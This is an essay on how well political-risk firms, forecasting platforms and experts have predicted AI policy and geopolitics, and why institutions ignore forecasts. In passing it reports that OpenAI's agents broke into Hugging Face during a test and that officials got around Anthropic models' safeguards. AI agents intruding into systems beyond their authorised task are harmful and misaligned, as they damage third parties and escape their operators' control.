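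Oetzel, Bettis and Zenner (2001), in *Country risk measures*, reached a much harsher conclusion. They examined 11 commercial measures across 17 countries and 19 years and found them "very poor at predicting actual realized risks". However, they used currency swings to represent risk in general, and these are only a loose measure of political risk. A government can seize a factory without moving its currency, and a currency can crash because of bad monetary policy. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using the ratings to predict financial crises than against using them to predict seizures.

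The strongest evidence for the ICRG comes from *Political Risk Spreads*, an earlier paper by Bekaert, Harvey and their co-authors, which found that the ratings predicted political-risk insurance claims and news of political-risk events. Christopher McKee, who owns PRS, cited the paper in PRS Group's *Geopolitical Risk and the US Election* and wrote that the accuracy of the firm's forecasts "has never been in doubt". The paper supports a narrower claim, that countries with worse ratings tend to have more trouble later. The ratings could therefore help a developer choose between sites in two countries, but they don't give the chance of a particular event by a particular date.

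McKee also reported that his team had told him in March 2024 that Trump would win that November. He published this after the election and gave no probability. His account may well be true, but a forecast that outsiders first see after the result is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

PRS Group advertises in its *FAQ* that AI programs have projected the ICRG's composite scores a year ahead with 90% accuracy. Those scores are PRS's own ratings, so the figure doesn't measure how well the programs forecast coups or seizures. Ratings also change slowly, so repeating this year's score might do well too.

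Investors also use ratings to help predict share returns. *Political Risk, Economic Risk, and Financial Risk* (Erb, Harvey and Viskanta, 1996) found that country-risk measures, including the ICRG's, carry information about future returns. One of its tests compared the later returns of countries whose ratings had risen with those of countries whose ratings had fallen. This is weaker evidence of political foresight than it sounds, because investors demand higher returns for holding shares in risky countries, so a rating can be related to returns without predicting any event.

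### The newspaper index

The geopolitical risk index of the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello counts newspaper articles about geopolitical tensions instead of relying on a panel of experts. It uses ten newspapers for the series since 1985 and three for a longer series that starts in 1900, according to Princeton University. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) shows that the index spikes around the two world wars, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

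Higher readings of the index predict lower investment and employment and a greater chance of economic disaster. Both threats and actual events contribute to these effects, and investment falls further in industries with greater exposure. A finance director could reasonably use the index to decide how much cash to hold.

It can't forecast the next war, though, because it rises when journalists start writing about one. And because it counts articles about wars, terrorism and military threats, a private letter like the one that restricted Nvidia's H20 sales would barely change it.

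### Understanding, access and speed

Political-risk firms can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that clients aren't mainly paying for point forecasts. According to Eurasia Group's *Political risk advisory*, clients get "unfettered access" to analysts, custom briefings and real-time help. A specialist who could explain the November chip rule on the afternoon it came out was worth paying, even if they had thought the rule unlikely the week before.

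Explaining a situation well can also improve other people's forecasts. In the study that compared US intelligence reports with an internal market, readers who disagreed with a report's implied probability were usually closer to the truth. A firm's essays could help a client in the same way even if the firm's own predictions were mediocre.

Political-risk analysts do work on forecasts. LSE's *Geopolitical risk in the era of Trump* (2025) lists questions that Eurasia Group was studying for its 900 clients, including whether the Gaza ceasefire would hold and whether the United States would invade Greenland. Anyone could score the answers if each question had a deadline. Looking back at 2025, Eurasia Group's founder, Ian Bremmer, found that the firm's list of risks for the year fell short on second-order effects, the consequences that follow from a headline event. Those effects are a large part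 of what clients pay to understand.

Dominic Barton, a former head of McKinsey and former Canadian ambassador to China, has criticized the way companies use political-risk advice. He told Fortune in August 2026 that they must "move away from the after-dinner speaker", the retired politician who entertains a board with reminiscences. In *Geopolitical risk needs to move away from the ‘after-dinner speaker’* (Gordon, 2026), he proposes that chief executives ask how much debt they can carry, whether they could survive trouble with customers or suppliers, where their data should sit and where to incorporate. These questions are about a company's own exposure, and it has to answer most of them itself.

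Barton is a strategic counselor to Eurasia Group, so the complaint is also an advertisement for a deeper and presumably more expensive service. The firm still offers the older service, promoting Bremmer, Kupchan and Sparks as speakers in *Speaking Engagements*. Clients share the blame. Marino and Rodban write that clients mostly seek political advice after a decision is final, to satisfy a compliance requirement, and no forecast can help by then.

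A developer can get more from a retained analyst by sending the exposure map before the call and asking about one row. For the Malaysian site, it might ask how likely Commerce is to license a shipment by 28 February, and write down the answer and the date. Some analysts will refuse to give a number, but the developer can still ask them which officials decide, what those officials want from Malaysia and what would change their minds, then have its own forecasters turn the answers into a probability.

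## How forecasts of AI policy have fared

Political-risk analysts rarely put numbers on their views about AI, but forecasting platforms do, and a few of their questions about AI law and geopolitics have now closed. Metaculus users write many of that site's questions. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked whether Europe's law would cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) asked whether a developer of the most advanced models would emerge in a non-democracy. The RAND entries below come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* and, in the last row, from its *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025).

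| Question | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | Metaculus crowd | By September 2023 | 85% | Yes |
| EU AI Act includes rules on foundation models | Metaculus crowd | By July 2024 | 99% | Yes |
| Three or more frontier labs jointly promise to limit their AI's capabilities before 2026 | Metaculus crowd | September 2025 | 4% | No |
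| US passes a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 | Metaculus crowd | October 2025 | 1% | No |
| US enacts a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026 | RAND crowd | December 2025 | 1% | No |
| US imposes controls aimed at frontier model development by 31 July 2026 | RAND crowd | Opened November 2025 | None on public display | Probably no |

The last outcome is "probably no" because RAND's criteria excluded any measure limited to a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models. This was a very direct control on frontier AI, but it applied only to Anthropic. The same kind of exclusion kept the H20 licence requirement out of question 1554.

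### Right answers that prove little

The scores are excellent. A 1% forecast of something that doesn't happen earns a Brier score of 0.0001. But most of these probabilities were given late, when the answer was nearly clear. The European question resolved on 12 July 2024, the day the AI Act appeared in the EU's official journal, and by then a forecaster could reach 99% just by reading the text. A forecast would have been much more useful in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules on foundation models.

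Question 1554, on broad new chip controls in 2025, shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on when it is made. The RAND crowd's forecast was 56% at the end of July and 10% in early December, and its final forecast was 5%. If the platform had scored only the July forecast, the Brier score would have been 0.31, worse than answering 50%. A developer signing a contract that August would have had the 56% forecast to work from.

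The RAND crowd deserves some credit on federal legislation. Its forecast was already 1% in June 2025, almost seven months before the deadline. But that summer Congress was fighting over a different proposal, a ban on state AI laws. Josh Geltzer, a former White House lawyer, wrote in Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026* that the ban nearly passed as part of a budget bill. A compliance team would have learned more from a question about the ban, since a whole set of its state duties depended on whether the ban passed.

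The sample is also tiny. RAND and Metaculus asked almost the same question about federal legislation, so the "no" answers, including the one to question 1554, amount to three separate outcomes. Even if the true chance of each event had been 20%, far above the crowds' final forecasts, there would have been about a 51% chance that none of them happened (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Three "no" outcomes therefore can't distinguish a crowd that knows the chance is 1% from one that merely assumes nothing will change.

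A forecast of no change is hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Individual forecasters beat neither a rule that always predicts no change nor one that extends the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. Most questions about whether a government will act by a certain date are like that too.

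### Would Washington act before 2027?

In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and AI experts. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reported that participants saw only a low likelihood of meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 unless an incident came first. 2027 is less than a month away, so the forecast can almost be scored, but the result depends on what counts as "meaningful" action.

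The forecast has held up if regulation means a general AI law from Congress, but it failed within six months if executive action counts too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and the AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. The next administration undid both, so a strict judge might not count them. The June 2026 order is harder to dismiss because it forced a developer to withdraw products it had just launched.

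No catastrophe had prompted that order. The workshop defined even a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a head of state, cabinet member or similar official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*), which is a weakness rather than a disaster. OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face until the following month.

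The participants were, however, most hopeful about two of the policies they considered, restricting access to models through developers' interfaces and export controls on the models themselves. The US government used a version of these export controls against Anthropic. The participants seem to have been better at judging which measures would matter than whether a government would adopt one.

None of this is strong evidence about forecasters in general. Around 20 people took part, and on average five or six answered each question. Metaculus warned readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

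One of the workshop's groups also wrote a story to illustrate a future in which governments agree to pause AI development. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which is close to what happened. Export controls have left China at least five years behind, and it hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4. In reality, by late 2025 one estimate put the American lead at seven months. The story was a scenario and shouldn't be scored as a prediction, but other writers have also guessed well about technology and badly about politics.

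Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compared the technical forecasts with the political and social ones in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, which mostly didn't happen. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario he wrote with others, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that AI progress follows fairly steady curves that a forecaster can extend, while no curve exists for how Democrats will think about AI risk or who will influence the president.

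### Expert predictions for 2026

Specialists in AI policy made many predictions at the start of the year, almost all without numbers. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues) has contributions from six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Just Security, a journal on law and security policy, collected views from twelve people. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, published *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*. The table lists some of their clearest claims, judged on events up to early December.

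| Prediction for 2026 | Expert or publisher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large binding international agreements on AI are unlikely | Michael Horowitz, CFR | Right so far |
| States go on regulating AI while Washington doesn't | David Rubenstein, Just Security | Right so far; New York completed the RAISE Act in March |
| Many people turn to the courts over harm from AI | Scott Singer, Just Security | Right in spirit; California sued OpenAI, though "many" has no threshold |
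| The US doubles down on exporting its AI technology | Atlantic Council | Mixed; the November rule added licences for five countries |
| Pressure to reverse the sale of H200 chips to China intensifies | Chris McGuire, CFR | Too vague; no measure of pressure |
| AI-run hacking campaigns become the norm | Teddy Nemeroff, Just Security | Too vague; no definition of "norm" |
| Model welfare is to 2026 what artificial general intelligence was to 2025 | Kat Duffy, CFR | Too vague; no unit of comparison |
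| The US–China truce on trade and technology breaks down "at some point" | Geoffrey Gertz, Just Security | No deadline, so it can't be wrong |

Half the claims can't be scored, and the three that proved correct all predicted a continuation of what had happened in 2025. Even Horowitz's clear statement would be more precise with a number. US intelligence agencies use "unlikely" to mean 20% to 45%, which would be a very high estimate for a large binding treaty within a year, so he presumably meant something much lower. Several other contributors made no prediction. Adam Segal listed four aspects of Chinese AI to watch, and Jessica Brandt posed open questions.

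Gertz's entry was still among the more useful. He argued that the administration had paused new technology restrictions on China for fear of upsetting the truce, and he warned companies not to plan as though the pause were permanent. A developer weighing a Malaysian lease could have drawn the right lesson from that, even though the November rule applied to data centres in other countries rather than to China itself. If Gertz had written "a new US chip control meant to limit Chinese access by the end of 2026: 60%", the developer would also have had a number to compare with the lease's 20% threshold.

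Duffy listed June 2026 as the date when Colorado's AI Act would come into force. Rubenstein noted that the legislature had already delayed the law and that the governor and attorney general had backed the industry's effort to weaken it, and concluded that further setbacks were likely. A company deciding whether to hire compliance staff needed Rubenstein's forecast, because Duffy gave only the scheduled date.

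### What a survey of experts measures

Surveys collect more opinions, but their questions are often about dates too distant to score. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports expectations for 2035. More than 80% of the foreign-policy experts surveyed expected AI governance to be fragmented by then, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. They saw an agreement between the US and China as the most likely route to binding rules. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) also has a ten-year horizon.

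These percentages are the shares of experts who expect an outcome, so a result of 80% doesn't mean they give it an 80% chance. If each of the 350 experts thought fragmented governance had a 55% chance, all of them would "expect" it and the survey would report 100%. Similarly, the most likely route to a treaty may still be very unlikely, and Brandt and Segal themselves call it a dim prospect.

More than 70% of the survey's respondents said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in governance. The Hugging Face break-in led to subpoenas and to California's lawsuit. But the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over how the military could use Claude, the June order followed a reported weakness in safeguards, and the November chip rule was about Chinese access to computing power. One year of events can't refute a forecast about the next decade, but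 it suggests that an institution shouldn't watch only for accidents.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a smaller exercise that did produce a probability, a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They used the IDEA protocol, in which people estimate privately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. On average they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The paper counts a project as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. The June order met neither condition, although it gave officials a good deal of power over who could use a model. Nobody can score the forecast until an AI system achieves the tenfold speedup.

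### When policy depends on how fast AI improves

Like many forecasts about AI regulation, the 34% depends on a technical prediction as well as a political one. Superforecasters have a poor record on the technical part. The institute's 2022 tournament asked about three AI benchmarks and the year when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

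| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but they were wrong as well. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters don't underrate every technology.

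More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Experts did better overall but still made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

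To see how such an error carries over into policy, suppose a government would have a 40% chance of restricting AI models within a year if they reached some dangerous level of skill, and a 2% chance if they didn't. With $c$ as the chance that models reach that level, the chance of a restriction is

$$0.4c + 0.02(1-c)$$

If $c$ is 9.7%, the superforecasters' average in the table, the policy forecast is 5.7%. It rises to 11.3% at the experts' 24.6%, and to 40% if the models already have the skill. The forecaster's view of politics is the same in all three cases. A team should therefore ask for $c$ and the two conditional chances separately, and get $c$ from people who work closely with the technology. It can then update the policy forecast the day a new model comes out.

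Superforecasters may be correcting their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 with the same people's forecasts nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society. Superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, which closed more than half of the gap between them.

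In a few LEAP questions, panelists forecast what share of the panel will later agree that something has happened, because no outside source could settle the matter. These are forecasts of the panel's opinion rather than of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its text after readers objected to how it had reported one such question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

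### The odds of a treaty

In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had asked two AI forecasting systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander says the movement he belongs to has been spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, so he had a reason to want a higher number.

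Alexander doubts the systems because forecasters have proved themselves on elections and wars within the next year or so, not on strange events that would reshape a whole society. He adds that AI experts, including safety advocates, have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. The benchmark results support him on that, but they bear only on whether AI will become alarming enough for the two governments to want a treaty. Whether rivals would then let each other monitor their most valuable computers is a question of ordinary diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and didn't sign a treaty with inspections until 1987. So 5% might be reasonable for someone who expects very rapid AI progress, but Alexander's argument doesn't justify 30%.

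We may never know which forecaster was right. Alexander doesn't mention a deadline, and even with one, forecasts of 1%, 2.2% and 5% would get Brier scores of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.0025 after a year without a treaty. Telling those forecasters apart would take hundreds of comparable questions, and there is only one treaty of this kind to ask about.

### Before the shocks of 2026

The quiet questions test whether forecasters can recognise that nothing is about to happen. To test whether they can foresee shocks, one can take the year's shocks and look for any probabilities published beforehand.

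No one seems to have published a probability for the Pentagon's decision in February to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Eurasia Group had warned in January that companies out of favour with the president could suffer, but it gave no probability and didn't name Anthropic. After the Pentagon imposed the label, Metaculus asked whether it would still apply on 1 May. That question was useful for planning around how long the label would last, but it came too late to help anyone prepare for the decision itself.

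The June order came closest to having a forecast. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the order. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed a LEAP survey that asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If the risk were the same every month, 25% by 2028 would imply about 1.5% a month if the date means the start of the year, or about 1% if it means the end.

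The order didn't count against the forecast, because Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. The panel's more cautious members also made a good point in arguing that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication. Those who expected early action thought the first plausible trigger was a set of EU powers due in August, and hardly anyone seems to have considered action by Washington in June. For a safety team abroad that had built its work on Fable 5, losing access after the release was at least as bad as never getting it.

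Nobody appears to have published a probability for the Hugging Face break-in or the lawsuit that followed, either. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University warned in Just Security's collection that governments weren't ready for AI agents capable of carrying out attacks with little human oversight, but she had in mind agents belonging to states and other attackers, not to an American developer running a test. The LEAP survey also had a question about harm from AI, but its threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and an incident can transform a company's legal position while falling far short of that. The median expert gave harm on that scale a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which makes roughly 15% by 2031.

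Question 1554 closed at the end of 2025 and RAND's question on frontier model development closed on 31 July 2026, both before the chip rule of 16 November. A forecaster could have answered both correctly without having any reason to warn anyone about the rule.

A question about a broad class of events would have caught more of these. "Will a US agency order a developer to withdraw or restrict an AI model that is already on sale by 31 December 2026?" covers the June order without anyone having to guess the company, the department or the legal power. An institution can go further and estimate how often shocks of any kind arrive. The Pentagon's label, the drone strikes on Gulf data centres, the June order and the November rule make four in the first eleven months of 2026. If such events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next three months is

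$$1 - e^{-4 \times 3/11} \approx 0.66$$

The list was chosen with hindsight, and 2026 was an unusual year, so the true figure could easily be 40% or 80%. Even 40% is far higher than the roughly 1% that a careful forecaster would have given any one of the four events in the month it happened.

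## Why institutions leave forecasts unused and how to build a unit that is used

US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting market for ten years, but it had almost no effect on their reports. People who knew the market first-hand have since explained why. AI developers, funders and regulators would face many of the same obstacles, and they would also have a stake in the events they forecast.

### A market without an owner

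In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a market for bets on geopolitical events. It closed the market the same year because of controversy over betting on national security, as Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen recount in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022). US intelligence agencies tried again in 2010 with an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, and researchers later compared its accuracy with that of classified reports.

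*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes what happened to the market. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. IARPA had helped launch the market, but IARPA's job is to develop new methods, so it needed another office to take over the market and get its forecasts into finished analysis. The National Intelligence Council took on the role and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

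One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market in all that time, which is at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. The estimate leaves out officials who looked at the market without citing it. The same person said the market's output was hard to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources. Agencies used the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from its polls into a finished report.

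Other programmes had similar problems. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) counts a dozen forecasting initiatives that DARPA and IARPA launched between 2008 and 2018, nearly all of which ended during the Trump years. Some had run their course. Others fell into what defence officials call the "valley of death", the gap between a successful research project and a permanent, funded programme.

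### What insiders blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. Half had spent at least 12 years in government, and their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office has the job of running them |
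| Lack of interest | 56% | Officials can't see how a probability helps them act |
| Doubt about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials don't know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Opacity | 8% | People distrust an unfamiliar method |

One interviewee, discussing bureaucratic politics, said that in government "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Others thought the prediction market threatened people's careers because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's and kept a record of who had been wrong. A former analyst had assumed the people using it didn't have enough real work to do.

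The complaint about interest is partly about the questions forecasters choose. An interviewee said that forecasting's supporters had tried to make analysis more accurate instead of more useful. Another argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, and forecasters should leave those choices alone, but the difference matters for the Malaysian lease because its threshold is 20%.

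The percentages are approximate because the researchers inferred the obstacles from answers to their main question, which asked how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage. They counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them linked it to that obstacle, so the average answer counted towards 1.8 of the five. The interviewees mostly came from the researchers' own contacts, and all of them already knew about the platforms. Horowitz had also been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. The study therefore shows what a friendly, well-informed group believes went wrong, which may differ from the real causes.

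The figure for opacity is probably too low, because people who hardly used the market had little chance to find it confusing. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method or of who was in the crowd. One said that readers struggle with a probability without the reasoning behind it.

Many interviewees thought that a senior "champion" could fix most of this. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to include it. One thought that a few stories of forecasts that had changed a senior official's decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Such stories may persuade officials, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because even a bad forecaster is sometimes right.

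The researchers also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% said yes. Some thought a rule was the only way to get people to invest in the system, and one thought it would stop managers from cherry-picking. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality or resist it. Some analysts never used structured analytic techniques even after they became compulsory, which supports the opponents' view.

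Ciocca and colleagues also describe 25 interviews. Some of their quotations match those in the other paper almost word for word, so the two papers probably draw on the same conversations and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Nearly all the interviewees thought that an analyst who disagrees with the crowd's forecast should explain why, though many disliked the idea of putting a forecast in every report. A lab could adopt this milder rule, so that an executive could still sign a large contract against the forecast but would have to explain why in two sentences.

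### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND initiative

Two later programmes had different owners. Cosmic Bazaar belongs to the British government, which launched it in 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative succeeded CSET's Foretell.

| | US internal market | Cosmic Bazaar | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IARPA, and for a time the National Intelligence Council | Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment | CSET, then the University of Maryland, then RAND |
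| Forecasters | 4,300 US staff and contractors with clearances | About 2,000 by 2023, from 41 departments and several allies | 3,433, including members of the public |
| Forecasts | 190,000 | 19,000 by November 2021 | 200,901 |
| Public evidence of use | 10 to 20 citations | None | Several research projects |
| Status in December 2026 | Closed | Unclear | Closed |

Cosmic Bazaar asks officials to forecast anonymously, using only public information. According to *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, a former intelligence officer's account in Arc Digital, it had about 200 regular forecasters and 30 to 40 open questions at a time. Users could vote for one another's comments and attend seminars on the topics. The site ranked them by accuracy but offered no other reward.

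Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. Its main advantage over the American market was that its owner had an ongoing responsibility to improve intelligence analysis across government. But their evidence that it had succeeded was the number of people who took part. The British government doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were accurate or whether any minister acted on them.

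In February 2023 INFER, as the RAND initiative was then called, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet and compare the answers (INFER, 2023). Little about Cosmic Bazaar seems to have become public since, and it isn't clear whether it still operates.

In May 2025 RAND (2025) said its forecasting initiative aimed to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions". The following March, RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) still listed the initiative among the division's programmes. By August 2026 RAND had shut the platform and left a read-only archive. Its notice did not explain why.

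It closed despite being active. In its review of the year, RAND (2024) reported 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions by people in 66 countries. Its 50 "Pro Forecasters" consistently beat the wider crowd, and it hired six of them to work directly with RAND's analysts. One team, studying China's ability to make advanced chip-printing machines, compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts.

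The review devoted much more space to researchers' plans for the forecasts than to decisions that had changed. The forecasts usually had to pass from the crowd to a RAND researcher and then to an official, and either could lose interest. The programme also had three hosts in about six years and spent roughly two years with each, which is shorter than a five-year lease that an AI developer might be deciding on.

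The closure also undercuts a Federation of American Scientists proposal to revive the idea in government, which had named the RAND initiative as one of two possible hosts for a new American programme. RAND researchers still see a role for forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as an addition to established methods rather than a replacement, which might reassure analysts who fear for their status.

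In 2021 and 2022, experts interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues gave an average 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period hasn't ended, but the forecast will be hard to score because "adopt" could mean anything from running a pilot to including a paragraph in the president's briefing.

### The dispute over philanthropic money

Philanthropists have paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported INFER and Metaculus and paid for the white paper by Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen. A commenter in the discussion *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* called the platforms' publicly visible effects underwhelming for the money. The commenter said the platforms might have influenced decision-makers privately, but doubted it.

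In 2026, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* claimed that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had become infatuated with forecasting and kept funding it despite limited results. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so they would have gained status if people valued forecasting highly. In the debate that followed, they estimated total spending at very roughly $100 million and accepted that forecasting can be useful, but not in proportion to that sum.

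The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advised senior US national security officials and supported research at British and American agencies. The institute can't publish most of the details because the work is confidential.

The clearest public example comes from the institute's 2022 tournament, where forecasters expected that models would soon get near-perfect scores on most existing AI benchmarks. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this was one reason it launched a call for proposals for better benchmarks, and it cited the tournament in the call. The chief executive also thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to trace, and admitted that its impact had so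 far fallen well short of what they had hoped.

The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will overrate it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. The institute says it shares its case studies with its funders, who judge their value. This provides some check, but the funders have already backed the work and may not judge it strictly. An outsider bound by such an agreement could interview ten of the decision-makers and ask what each would have done without the forecast.

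On the public record, the critic has the stronger case, at least about platforms whose questions nobody had asked for. In the benchmark example, a forecast helped shape a funder's choice of grants, but this is little evidence about governments or labs. The argument for ending all funding is weaker, because some forecasting takes very little work. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts wrote that the survey's impact was unclear, but that setting up the 2026 edition had taken only 18 hours.

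### What it is worth to be heard

The Malaysian lease, with its possible $10 million saving and $40 million loss, helps to show why use matters so much. Suppose the executives put the chance of refusal at 25%, so they plan to sign in the United States. They could commission a well-calibrated forecast, which they expect to come back at either 10% or 40%, with equal probability. At 40% they would keep their plan. At 10% they would switch to Malaysia and gain $5 million on average. If $q$ is the chance that they act on what they read, the forecast is worth

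$$q \times 0.5 \times (0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40) = 2.5q \text{ million dollars}$$

If $q$ is 10%, that is $250,000. A sharper forecaster, whose answer would be either 5% or 45%, would raise this to $375,000. Keeping the original forecaster but raising $q$ to 30% would bring it to $750,000. A unit that executives mostly ignore should therefore spend its next month with the head of compute instead of improving its statistical methods.

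### Forecasters with a stake

At an AI developer, the staff who lobby on a bill often know the most about it because they talk to the people writing it. But they also have reasons to bias their estimates. An alarming probability can help them get a bigger lobbying budget, and a low one can help them if they have told the chief executive that the bill is under control. Lobbying may also change the outcome, so the lab needs one forecast that assumes it lobbies and another that assumes it doesn't. If a lab publishes a forecast about a bill it opposes, readers should treat the forecast as part of the lab's campaign against the bill.

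People may also be reluctant to forecast bad news. Staff at a lab may hold shares in it, and few people want to tell its founders that a government will probably restrict the product they have just launched. Interviewees in the American study said analysts similarly feared criticism. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using forecasts to bring out concerns that people won't raise in front of their superiors. Making forecasts anonymous, as Cosmic Bazaar does, makes that easier. But in a team of five, everyone can guess who wrote 80%, so a small lab should collect forecasts from 20 or 30 people across the company.

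Secret forecasts are hard to trust because an institution can leave out its misses. A lab can partly solve this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that can't be used to reconstruct the file. The lab publishes the fingerprint in January and the file in December, and anyone can then confirm that the forecasts haven't changed. The file needs a long random string in it, or an outsider could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the fingerprint matched. It should also hold all the forecasts for the period, because otherwise the lab could make dozens of files and reveal only the flattering ones.

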